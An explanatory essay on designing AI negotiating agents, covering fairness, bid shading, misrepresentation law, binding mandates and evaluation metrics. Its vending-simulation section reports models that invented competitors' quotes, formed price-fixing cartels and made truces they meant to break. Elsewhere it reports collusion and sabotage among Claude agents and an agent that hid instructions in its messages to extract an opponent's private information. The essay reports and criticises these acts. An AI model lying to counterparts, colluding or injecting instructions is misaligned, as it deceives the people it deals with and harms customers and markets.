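A better argument for fairness is that one company's agent may represent both the seller and the buyer. An extra $30 for one customer is then $30 less for another, so the company's customers gain nothing as a group, and they lose every deal that fails because both agents held out. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic is looking at "negotiating norms" for cases in which users' interests may conflict. A person who buys about as often as she sells should want such norms, but a landlord would do worse under them because he is always on the same side.

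The buyer's interests also matter in themselves. Most people wouldn't do just anything to a stranger for $30, and sending an agent doesn't change what they owe him. This matters more if the buyer has a weak agent or none. The French technology site Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents for subscribers to two of its paid plans, and that Meta charges people who exceed their free use of Muse. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who led the MIT negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that agents could help people who could never afford a negotiator, but could widen the gap if the best ones go mainly to the well-off.

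*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) also raises the concern about inequality, and considers auctions as a way for agents to divide resources fairly. Fairness would then depend on the market's rules rather than on each agent, so an agent could bid for its own user without being unfair. Auctions suit markets in which many people want the same things, but they don't help much when there is only one buyer for one bicycle.

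### Honest and shaded bids

The sealed-bid model from the section on concessions can quantify this disagreement. As before, the buyer's limit v and the seller's limit are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and any trade happens at the price halfway between the bid and the ask. An honest agent submits its user's true limit, while an agent that *shades* submits a price more favorable to its user, so a buyer's agent bids less than v.

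If both agents are honest, they make every worthwhile trade and split each gain evenly. The average gain is 1/6, counting failed negotiations as zero, so each side gains 1/12 on average.

Now suppose that only the buyer's agent shades. A bid of b beats every ask below b, which happens with probability b. Those asks average b/2, so the price averages 3b/4, and

buyer's expected gain = b × (v − 3b/4).

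The buyer's expected payoff is largest at b = 2v/3, where it equals v²/3. Averaged over all values of v, that is 1/9. The honest seller earns an average of b/4 per trade, or b²/4 = v²/9 when cases without a trade are included, which averages 1/27 over all values of v.

If both agents shade, each expecting the other to do the same, they reach the linear equilibrium and expect 9/128 each. For limits that could be anywhere from $250 to $450, we multiply everything by $200:

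| Policies | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both honest | 1/12 ($16.67) | 1/12 ($16.67) | $33.33 |
| Buyer shades, seller honest | 1/9 ($22.22) | 1/27 ($7.41) | $29.63 |
| Both shade | 9/128 ($14.06) | 9/128 ($14.06) | $28.13 |

Shading gains the buyer $5.55 per negotiation against an honest seller, but costs the seller $9.26. If one agent follows the equilibrium plan (and never bids beyond its own limit), the other earns $10.42 by being honest and $14.06 by shading. So each agent should shade whether its counterpart is honest or follows the equilibrium plan. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because when both agents shade, each user earns $14.06 instead of the $16.67 they would earn if both were honest.

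Two users with honest agents would each earn only $2.60 more than two users whose agents shade. The larger risk is for a user whose agent is the only honest one, who would lose more than half of what they would earn if both agents were honest.

### When honest bidding can pay

The problem is worst when strangers trade once, can't see each other's policies and leave no record, as in most sales of used bicycles. An agent that bids honestly in such a market gives the other party a better deal and gets nothing in return.

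Firms that trade repeatedly are in a better position. Suppose each firm's agent bids honestly until it catches the other shading, and shades from then on. An agent that shades gains $5.55 today and loses $2.60 in every later sale, so shading loses money overall if the firms expect more than about two further sales. They do if, after each sale, there is at least a 68% chance that they'll trade again.

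The seller's agent needs many bids to detect shading, however, because a single bid of $350 may come from an honest buyer whose limit is $350 or from one who would have paid $400. If limits are spread evenly from $250 to $450, an honest buyer bids above $383 a third of the time, but one that shades by the formula above never does. The chance that an honest buyer makes ten bids with none above $383 is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. The buyer's agent could avoid detection by occasionally bidding high, but it would give up some of its profit.

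Recognition helps even between strangers. If two agents can prove that they run the same honest program, they can bid honestly with each other and shade with everybody else. If they can't tell who they are facing, the designer has to choose one policy for all counterparts, and market share decides which is better. Say that the designer's agents meet each other in a share m of negotiations, and the other agents follow the equilibrium plan. Honesty earns the designer's users

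16.67m + 10.42(1 − m),

which is more than $14.06 once m exceeds 7/12, or about 58%. Few companies have that much of a market, so most would need some form of recognition.

Even then, users supply their own limits, so the designer doesn't control the most important number. A bicycle seller who will take $300 and expects an honest buyer does best by telling her agent that her limit is $350. The agent, designed to report honestly, passes on the limit it was given. The checks discussed earlier would catch only some of these false reports.

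A shared intermediary can remove the reward for lying, but it can't recover the lost deals on its own. It could collect both limits, allow a sale only when they are at least $50 apart, and set the price that two shaded bids would have produced. Each agent could then report its true limit, because the intermediary would do the shading. But the users would still average $14.06 each. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result implies that no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure for self-interested users can do better here. To average $16.67, the users would need an intermediary that can verify their limits, or they would have to be willing to be honest even when lying would earn them more.

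Agents that cooperate too readily also cause problems. According to Clubic, the French competition authority passed on companies' fears in July that agents negotiating prices with each other might collude. If two sellers' agents cooperate, they could keep prices high for every buyer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate among groups of Claude agents. A designer who wants agents to recognise each other should therefore allow honest bidding between a buyer and a seller but no agreements between competing sellers.

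### Stronger models and aggressive instructions in Project Deal

The sealed-bid model assumes that an agent carries out its policy perfectly. In Project Deal, Anthropic tested whether asking for a tougher policy changes anything. It ran four versions of the market at the same time with the same 69 employees. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one version, an all-Opus market, was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000 in total.

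The random assignment makes the comparison between models fairly trustworthy. The comparison between instructions is weaker, because employees chose their own style and Claude later read the interviews to decide who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions instead of others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points (not significant) | +5.2 percentage points (not significant) |
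| Price as a seller | +$2.68 | About +$1, allowing for asking prices (not significant) |
| Price as a buyer | −$2.45 | +$0.56 (not significant) |

The average item sold for $20.05, so a stronger model was worth about 12% or 13% of the price to either side. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several interested agents bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35.

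The results in the right-hand column are compatible with aggressive buyers paying anything from about $3 less to $4 more, a range calculated from the statistics that Anthropic gives. A saving of $3 would be as useful as switching to a better model. So the experiment gives no reason to expect much from an instruction such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first", but it doesn't prove that such an instruction is useless. It also provides little evidence about a payoff-maximising policy that code enforces, with prices calculated from a model of the buyer.

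The people whose agents did worse mostly didn't notice. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. An average near 4 could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but the participants' rankings also suggest that most didn't notice a difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. If they had chosen by tossing coins, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

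This weakens an argument on each side. The comparison with lawyers holds only if the agents are evenly matched, and these weren't. When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents, though the items weren't always the same. Equal budgets didn't prevent the imbalance. The argument from reputation is weaker too, because a buyer who doesn't know he overpaid won't warn anybody about the seller. Reputation can deter an agent from overcharging only if somebody publishes comparable prices.

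### Ruthless and cooperative agents in Project Swap

For Project Swap's book markets, Anthropic set the agents' instructions itself and repeated every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, half of the agents for the 201 participants had orders to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. These cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones.

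Ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher than cooperative ones on a scale from 0 to 1, according to Realtid, and an agent running on Opus scored 0.12 higher than one running on Haiku. If the two effects add up, a user with a cooperative Opus agent would expect to do better than one with a ruthless Haiku agent.

This is the best direct evidence that an agent can consider others at little loss to its user, but the setting made that unusually easy. The participants worked for the same company and were trading books they had chosen to give away. A swap also has no price, so a ruthless agent can't take an extra $30 as a seller can. The score is also imprecise. Clubic reports that it came from Claude's own ranking of the books, which only roughly matched the person's, so a book that scores slightly higher may not be one the person would enjoy more.

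That mismatch suggests working on how well agents understand their users, since an agent that knows which book its user wants can get it for her without being ruthless to anybody. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need a certificate like a broker's licence and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

### Warm and dominant styles in the MIT competition

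The MIT competition had far more data on style. The early version of *Advancing AI Negotiations* covers about 120,000 negotiations. The 253 participants came from more than 50 countries, and each participant's agent negotiated with all the others. In one scenario, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. In the others, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, the agents could gain by trading one issue for another.

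Vaccaro and her colleagues had a language model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and an understanding of the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often in all scenarios. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points for their own side. Their counterparts had a better impression of them.

When they reached a deal, though, warm agents got less out of it than cold ones, and dominant agents got more. Realtid's summary, that warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones, leaves this out. The warm agents' whole advantage in points came from avoiding failed negotiations. Suppose a cold agent gains $50 on the bicycle but closes only 75% of its sales, for an average of $37.50. A warm agent that gains $45 does better if it closes more than about 83%. But if the cold agent closed 95%, it would average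 $47.50, more than the warm agent could average even by closing every sale.

How warm the agent should be, like how fast it should concede, therefore depends on how much a failed negotiation would harm the user. A job candidate with one offer should want a warm agent, while a seller with a queue of buyers can use a colder one.

Warmth is also different from fairness, since an agent can be charming while it asks for $390. Vaccaro and her colleagues treated warmth and dominance as separate traits but didn't test whether they work well together, which a payoff-maximising designer would want to try. The evidence also comes from a single small model, GPT-4o-mini. The people who wrote the agents' instructions chose their own styles, so those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The agents' impressions of one another do seem to carry over to people. In 1,550 negotiations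 between humans and the agents, people's ratings were moderately correlated with those that other agents gave (r = 0.54).

Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents in the competition hid instructions in its messages that got its opponent to reveal private information. An order only to maximise the user's payoff doesn't rule that out, so even a designer who rejects fairness as a goal needs a list of forbidden methods.

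### What people choose when they delegate

The objection about consent would mostly disappear if users preferred fair terms anyway. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch tested this in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (2018). People who programmed an agent to play the ultimatum game made fairer offers and were less willing to accept unfair ones than people who played directly.

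De Melo and his co-authors think this happens because programming an agent makes people take a broader view, consider the other side and rely on social norms. In a further experiment, people who had to plan their decisions in advance also became fairer without an agent, so the cause may be the planning rather than the software. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) found a similar effect in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss.

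How users instruct their agents can reverse the effect. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. People cheated more when they delegated the reporting to a machine, especially if they could give it a general goal, such as profit, without spelling out what it should do. "Get me the best price" is that kind of goal, whereas "Refuse anything below $300, and tell the buyer about the scratch" tells the agent specifically what to do.

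A designer can use both findings by having the agent ask the user, in advance and in terms of actions, how it should treat the other side. The user will then probably choose fairer terms than she would by typing a goal into a box. But the form of the question affects the answer so much that a company can't treat its users' choices as proof of what they wanted all along.

### Mixed policies

The agent doesn't have to choose between ignoring the buyer and caring about him as much as about the user. It can count each dollar that he gains as worth some fraction w of a dollar to her, and maximise

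user's gain + w × buyer's gain.

For the final offer in the section on take-it-or-leave-it offers, where the buyer's ceiling could be anywhere from $300 to $500, the best price is then (800 − 500w)/(2 − w).

| Weight on the buyer | Final price | Chance of a sale | User's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $400 | 50% | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 0.25 | $386 | 57% | $48.98 | $32.65 |
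| 0.5 | $367 | 67% | $44.44 | $44.44 |
| 1 | $300 | 100% | $0 | $100.00 |

A weight of 0.25 costs the user about $1 on average and gives the buyer nearly $8 more. Nobody can estimate the range of ceilings precisely enough for that $1 to matter, so a small weight is easy to defend even to a user who cares only about money.

A weight of 1 would be very bad for her. An agent that cares equally about both sides wants the sale to go through and doesn't mind who gets the gain, so it asks for the lowest price she can accept. Caring about the total gain therefore doesn't ensure a fair split. Yet if everybody's agent used a weight of 1, a person who bought and sold equally often would average $50 per negotiation, compared with $37.50 if everybody used a weight of 0. This is the clearest example of the argument about everyone using the same agent, and the landlord's objection to it still holds.

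Another mixed policy lets the agent maximise the user's payoff as long as the counterpart keeps some minimum. For example, the agent might never take more than 70% of the surplus, which for the bicycle means a price of at most $370. This limit rarely affects the price with an ordinary buyer, because the agent can't see his ceiling and has to leave him a margin anyway. But if a buyer's weak agent reveals his $400 ceiling, a payoff-maximising seller would ask for $399, so the limit costs the user $29. If this happens with one buyer in ten, the average cost is about $2.90 per sale.

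A buyer could lie about his ceiling to raise his minimum, so the agent should calculate that minimum only from evidence it can check. If it finds none, it should follow fixed rules, such as not charging a buyer more because he is ill or desperate.

The designer can also let the user choose how hard the agent pushes, within limits. Her reservation value protects her, and the counterpart's minimum and the list of forbidden methods protect the buyer. The agent should show her the likely effect of each setting, such as "about $6 less on average, and a better chance of selling", because she can't tell from a label such as "friendly" that the setting costs her money. Code then has to turn the setting into prices, since Project Deal gives little reason to think that a word in the instructions will do so.

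Most users will probably keep the default setting, so it decides how the market behaves. For single sales between strangers, a sensible default is to give the buyer's payoff a small weight, such as 0.25, and to set a minimum for it. This default costs the user too little to count as disloyal, and graded refusal still protects her from buyers who demand most of the surplus. Firms that trade with each other every month have reason to start with the fair split and honest bids, and to depart from them only when the other side does. A user selling the bicycle to her neighbour can tell the agent to ask for $320.

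## What the agent may say, what it may sign and when to ask the user

The buyer asks the user's agent why he should pay $370 for the bicycle. The agent could decline to reveal that she would accept $300, claim that she won't take less than $370, invent another buyer who has offered $360, or describe a cracked frame as sound. Any of these might raise the price. Lawyers and courts accept keeping her limit private, mostly tolerate lying about it, and condemn inventing a rival buyer or misdescribing the frame.

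### From silence to lies

Lawyers are a useful comparison because they bargain for other people under written rules. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 prohibits a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. Most US states base their rules on the association's model, according to ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game*. The rule doesn't bind software or somebody selling her own bicycle, but the seller is still subject to the law of misrepresentation. A buyer who relied on a false statement about something important can usually cancel the sale, and can claim damages if the seller lied deliberately.

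| Act | Example | Rule 4.1 for US lawyers | Law of misrepresentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence about the limit | "I'd rather not discuss her minimum" | Allowed | Allowed |
| Overstated firmness | "She won't take less than $370" | Usually allowed | Rarely a ground for cancelling |
| Invented rival offer | "Somebody has offered $360" | Prohibited | Can be fraud |
| Misdescribed goods | "The frame is sound" | Prohibited | Buyer can usually cancel |

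Under the official comment on the rule, reproduced in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*, a lawyer must be truthful but generally has no duty to tell the other side relevant facts. The agent can therefore keep quiet about the $300. Silence about the goods is riskier, because an incomplete answer can mislead. A buyer who asks about the bicycle's condition and is told only about the new tyres may reasonably conclude that the frame has no crack.

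Lawyers have some freedom to overstate how firm their position is. In 2006 the bar association's ethics committee wrote that statements about a party's goals or willingness to compromise ordinarily don't count as false statements of material fact (reported in The Law for Lawyers Today, *Must Lawyers Always Tell the Truth Even When Negotiating Settlement Agreements*, 2024). The Legal Ethics Project poses the case of a lawyer who says that $12 a share is "all I will offer" for a company when the client has authorised $15. This statement is probably allowed, because the comment on the rule also exempts statements about what settlement a party intends to accept. "My client has forbidden me to go above $12" is harder to defend, because it is a specific claim about an instruction the client never gave.

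An invented rival offer is also specific, and it can be very profitable. In an earlier example, a buyer who thought the user's limit was somewhere between $250 and $350 did best by offering $325. If he believes that someone else has offered $360, he has to offer about $361, so the lie gains the user $36. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* excludes specific, verifiable false claims from permissible posturing. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord for allegedly inventing a rival's offer to rent the premises.

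A true statement can also mislead the buyer. The user's colleague has said he will pay $340 in four weeks, but there is an even chance he will change his mind. If the agent says "Somebody has offered $340", it leaves out the delay and the risk, which make the offer worth less to the user than $340 today. The agent could instead say "Somebody says he'll pay $340 next month", which is accurate and may still persuade the buyer.

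An agent can misdescribe goods without anybody lying. Arizona's rule requires actual knowledge that a statement is false, and it is hard to say what a program knows. Contract law avoids this problem because a buyer can often cancel the sale over an important false statement even if the seller believed it. The designer should therefore have the user fill in a short fact sheet about the bicycle and let the agent describe it only from that. If she tells the agent about the crack and then asks it to call the frame sound, the agent should refuse.

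### Whether bluffing is wrong

Of the four acts, only overstated firmness seriously divides ethicists. Albert Carr's *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968) argued that business resembles poker, where everybody expects bluffs and so nobody has grounds to complain. But the buyer of a used bicycle may not know the rules or have agreed to play, as poker players have. Thomas Carson's *Second Thoughts about Bluffing* (1993) argued more narrowly that misstating one's position is usually permissible when there is good reason to think the other side is doing the same. By that standard, the agent may not bluff a teenager who has just told it his real budget.

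There is also significant debate about whether lawyers may misstate a client's limit, according to *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, from the legal training provider PLI. Hope Todd writes in a column for the District of Columbia bar that Rule 4.1 "permits a degree of guile". *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations* criticizes the comment on the rule for relying on "generally accepted conventions" without explaining what they are or whether both sides must share them. This problem is more serious for software, since an agent may face a first-time buyer, a professional dealer and another company's program in the same hour.

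The practical case against letting the agent bluff is stronger than the moral one. A bare "I can't go lower" persuades few experienced buyers, and each exposed bluff makes the agent's real final offers less believable. The agent can truthfully say "My offer is $370," which puts nearly as much pressure on the buyer. It should call a price final only when its pricing code rules out a lower one.

### Lies in the vending-machine simulation

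An agent without such rules may discover profitable lies on its own. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists bargaining with suppliers among the model's tasks, and some of the suppliers try to cheat it. In the competitive version, the Arena, several models run rival machines and can write to, trade with and pay one another.

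Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier it had "a competing distributor quoting lower". In five Arena runs, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

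Fable 5 broke the rule against price-fixing even though it could state the rule. In one run it rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it anyway because an agreement could pass as "market stabilization". A designer therefore can't assume that a model that states the law correctly will obey it.

In July, Andon Labs set Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 and told each to make more money than the others. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Dagens adds that Opus 5 proposed some truces intending to break them, and that Sol talked its rivals into a minimum price of $2.15 a drink and then charged $2.14. Breaking a price-fixing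 agreement helps customers, so the count of broken truces is an odd measure of misconduct. A bargaining agent that makes promises it doesn't mean to keep, as these models did, is more worrying.

It isn't clear that lying earned the agents more money. Dagens reports that Opus 5 won, but its record average balance of $11,182 came from the version of the test without competitors. In the Arena, the competitive version, Sol finished first with about $7,400 and Opus 5 second with about $7,000, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Fable 5 finished third. Sol refunded customers $655 over six runs, and Opus 5 refunded $8.54.

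Some evidence points the other way. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) found none of the lying seen in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 paid its suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 had. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and Andon suspects that the model was losing track of its own records. Honesty probably explains at most part of the difference in prices.

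The models often identified the setting as a simulation, so they might behave better with real suppliers. Being caught also had no consequences, since every complaint to the simulated management got the same automatic reply. TechRepublic recommends adding explicit limits to any instruction to maximise profit, including bans on false claims and on coordinating prices with competitors. It cites a separate benchmark in which a plain instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. A stronger safeguard is to let the agent cite a rival offer only by selecting it from a list of recorded offers, just as code limits the prices it can submit.

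### When the user is bound

If the agent accepts an offer, the user usually has to honour it. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. The other party therefore doesn't have to show that the user saw the offer.

She can't blame the software either. Clubic points out that an AI agent is not a person, so it can't hold a mandate under the French Civil Code as a human representative can. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

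An agent that exceeds its instructions may still bind its user. When a human representative exceeds his, the principal is bound if her own conduct led the other side to believe that he had the power to make the deal. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. Few courts have considered how this applies to software, but a designer should expect them to reason similarly. If a user lets her agent sell through a website and it accepts $280, her private instruction to refuse anything below $300 probably won't undo the sale.

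Courts sometimes cancel a deal when one side knew that the other had made an obvious mistake, but not just because the price is absurd. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld automatic cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market rate. It looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the trading program and found that he hadn't set out to exploit anybody's mistake.

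The user could protect herself by showing the buyer the limits on her agent's authority, but showing him the $300 would give away most of her gain. She should therefore divide her instructions into a private part with the prices and a public part that describes what the agent may sell, what it may promise and how it makes a binding offer.

### What loyalty a provider could promise

In US law, a human agent must act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. He may not work for the other side or take its money without her consent, and he may not use her secrets for his own ends. He must also follow her lawful instructions, take reasonable care and tell her what she needs to know. These duties don't require him to press the counterpart for every advantage. Even a lawyer is "not bound" to do that, as *Out of Bounds Negotiations Ethics* notes.

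A program can't owe these duties, but the company that provides it could promise many of them in its terms of service. The most valuable promise would be to take no payment from counterparts, or at least to disclose it. Suppose a shop pays the provider 5% of each sale. The provider earns $20 if the buyer's agent sends him to the shop's $400 bicycle, but nothing if the agent saves him $50 by getting him the user's bicycle for $350. The provider could also promise to hide each user's limit from other customers' agents and to give each user a complete record of the offers made in her name.

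The company that provides the agent can't promise the best price. It also can't easily promise undivided loyalty, because a company with millions of users will often represent both sides of a sale. A law firm with that conflict normally turns down the new client or asks both clients for consent. The company can protect each user's secrets by running two separate copies of its agent that share no information. But it still decides how hard both copies bargain, so it should tell users how it decides this and when their counterpart is also a customer.

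### The reported talks with law firms

The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) is the best public evidence that a provider is working on these questions. It is the original source for the consultations mentioned earlier, which cover negotiating norms, how often an agent should consult its user, and signed mandates. According to NDTV Profit, the account of the talks with law firms comes from two people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic is also considering how wary an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid", the word Realtid quotes.

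Clubic attributes the idea of a signed mandate to a different person close to the company. Realtid compares the mandate to a power of attorney. All these claims come from unnamed sources in one newspaper article, so the outlets that repeat them don't confirm one another. The article is evidence that the company is exploring the subject, but not that it has adopted any rule.

The contract law described above already applies to models that transact on people's behalf. Anthropic said in April that the legal frameworks for such models "simply don't exist yet", which is true only of rules written specially for them.

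A signed mandate would let a buyer check that the agent acts for a real person, and would give the user proof of what she authorised in any later dispute with the provider. It would also make bluffs about authority easier to expose, because the buyer could check a claim such as "I'm not allowed to deliver". However, signing the mandate wouldn't make the model obey it.

### When to ask the user

Lawyers handle this problem partly by getting permission in advance. A US lawyer must let the client decide whether to settle and must tell the client about every offer, unless the client has already said which offers to accept or refuse. The lawyer consults the client within reason about how to reach a deal and may take any steps the job implies. A bargaining agent can work the same way, with a mandate that covers the common cases and a rule for the rest.

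For the price, it is possible to calculate what a question is worth. Take the earlier case in which the user is sure only that her walk-away option is worth between $285 and $315. Suppose that every value is equally likely, and that she would work out the exact figure if the agent asked. The buyer offers $305. Without asking, the agent should accept, since that gains her $5 on average. In a third of cases her true limit is above $305, and accepting then costs her $5 on average. Asking avoids that loss, so it is worth a third of $5, or $1.67. For any offer p from $300 to $315,

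value of asking = (315 − p)²/60.

Below $300 the agent would refuse if it couldn't ask, and the value falls in the same way towards $285.

| Offer | Value of asking |
| --- | --- |
| $300 | $3.75 |
| $305 or $295 | $1.67 |
| $310 or $290 | $0.42 |
| $315 or more, $285 or less | $0 |

If a message costs the user $1 in time and annoyance, the agent should ask only about offers between about $293 and $307. If there is also a 10% chance that the buyer leaves while waiting, asking about a $305 offer is worth 67 cents less, which leaves almost nothing after the $1 cost of the message.

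Asking the user is more worthwhile when the goods are expensive. At the middle of the range, asking is worth an eighth of the range's width. If a car seller's limit could lie anywhere within a $3,000 range, a question can be worth $375, so the agent should ask even if the seller has to leave a meeting to answer.

It also matters whether the user can undo the decision. If the website lets her cancel free of charge for a day, the agent can accept and tell her at once, and it doesn't risk losing the buyer. Combining the three considerations gives a simple rule:

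| Decision | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small stakes, well clear of the limit | Act and report later | Act and report at once |
| Small stakes, close to the limit | Act and report at once | Ask |
| Large stakes | Ask, unless the offer is about to expire | Ask |

The user should set the threshold for large stakes, measured by the most she could lose and not just the price. An unlimited promise to repair a $350 bicycle could cost more than the bicycle. The agent should ask her about some events whatever the price, such as a buyer wanting to pay outside the website or reporting a fault that isn't on the fact sheet.

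An agent that asks too often will train the user to approve everything without reading it. Three questions for each of 20 buyers would mean 60 messages about one bicycle. Each question should therefore contain the offer, the deadline and what the agent will do if she doesn't answer. The agent also shouldn't ask about low final offers that her refusal policy already covers, since asking would invite more such offers.

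### A sample mandate for the bicycle

The user signs both parts, and the buyer sees only the first. That part identifies the agent as software because buyers deserve to know, and because California prohibits trying to sell people something online by deceiving them about whether they are dealing with a bot.

The public part reads:

1. This software agent may sell one bicycle for me, until 6 p.m. on Sunday.
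2. Its offers and acceptances bind me only if it sends them through the website's offer form. Nothing it writes in the chat binds me.
3. It may promise delivery within five miles and up to $80 of repairs in the first 30 days. Any other promise needs my written approval.
4. The buyer pays through the website before I hand over the bicycle.
5. The frame has a scratch and the brake pads are worn. I know of no other faults.

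The private part reads:

1. Open at $450 and come down towards $350. Go lower only in answer to a final offer.
2. Before comparing an offer with the figures below, subtract $15 for delivery, $8 for the repair promise and $6 for each week of waiting.
3. Accept a final offer worth more than $307 to me. Refuse one worth less than $293. Ask me about anything in between. If I don't answer within an hour, accept $300 or more and refuse the rest.
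4. Keep these figures, my reasons for selling and my address private. I'll give the buyer my address after he pays.
5. Describe the bicycle only from the public part. Mention another offer only if you have a record of it, and include its conditions.
6. Never call a price final unless you will refuse to go lower.
7. Make no agreement with other sellers about prices.
8. Stop and ask me if the buyer wants to pay in another way, reports a new fault or tries to change your instructions.
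9. Send me a record of every offer when the sale closes or the mandate expires.

If another buyer makes a firm offer of $320, the agent may raise the figures in the third private instruction without asking the user, but only the user may lower them.

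## Testing the agent before and after release

An agent may not follow its written mandate, so the designer has to test the agent in many trial negotiations. In a trial, unlike a real sale, the designer sets both sides' limits and can calculate what the agent should have achieved.

### Five measures

Write s for the seller's limit, b for the buyer's limit and p for the price. A worthwhile deal is possible when b is greater than s. The measures for a selling agent are:

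- *Breach rate*: the number of deals with p below s, divided by the number of deals.
- *Closing rate*: the share of possible deals that the agent makes.
- *Share won*: the average of (p − s)/(b − s) over all cases where a deal is possible, counting a failed negotiation as zero.
- *Surplus realised*: the sum of b − s over the deals made, divided by its sum over all possible deals.
- *Correct refusals*: the share of cases with b below s that end without a deal.

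Suppose two agents each try to sell the bicycle to six buyers. The user's limit is $300 throughout.

| Buyer's limit | Careful agent | Agreeable agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | $370 | $310 |
| $360 | $336 | $306 |
| $340 | $320 | $290 |
| $320 | No deal | $302 |
| $280 | No deal | $270 |
| $250 | No deal | $240 |

| Measure | Careful agent | Agreeable agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deal rate | 3/6 = 50% | 6/6 = 100% |
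| Breach rate | 0/3 = 0% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Closing rate | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Share won | (0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 45% | (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.1)/4 = 1% |
| Surplus realised | $200/$220 = 91% | $150/$220 = 68% |
| Correct refusals | 2/2 = 100% | 0/2 = 0% |

The agreeable agent has twice the deal rate of the careful agent, but it loses the user $82 in total, while the careful agent gains her $126. An agent that accepts every first offer has a perfect deal rate, so a designer who keeps whichever version closes the most deals will end up with an agent like that.

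The share won equals the closing rate times the average share in completed deals, here 75% × 60%, so a designer can tell whether a weak result comes from lost deals or from poor prices. The measure gives a $20 surplus the same weight as a $100 one, so the total gain in dollars is worth reporting too. Liang and Xu also count the rounds, which matters if delay hurts the user. A sale at exactly $300 isn't a breach, but *PieArena* (2026), a set of realistic negotiation scenarios, points out that someone who gains nothing from a deal may sensibly prefer to avoid the effort and risk.

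Current models differ much more in the prices they get than in the deals they close. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 13 language models through 1,800 negotiations each. Twelve closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but the share of the surplus they won ranged from 52% to 69%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest closing rate of all 13, at 99.9%, and the lowest share of the twelve. For the bicycle, with its $100 surplus, that range corresponds to selling prices from $352 to $369.

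### How many trials are enough

Suppose the agent faces 300 buyers who can't afford the bicycle and never sells at a loss. An agent that sold at a loss to 1% of such buyers, on average, would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing this test, so the tested agent's true rate could be about 1%. In general, if the agent makes no loss-making sales in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 10% for 30 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. At a rate of 1%, a service that meets 10,000 such buyers a year would make about 100 loss-making sales.

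Only trials that pressure the agent to break its limit should count. A thousand easy sales at $370 give almost no evidence of what it will do when the buyer has only $280. The trials must also differ from one another, because a model with its randomness switched off will usually answer the same messages in the same way. If the designer finds a breach and fixes it, the count should restart from zero with new cases.

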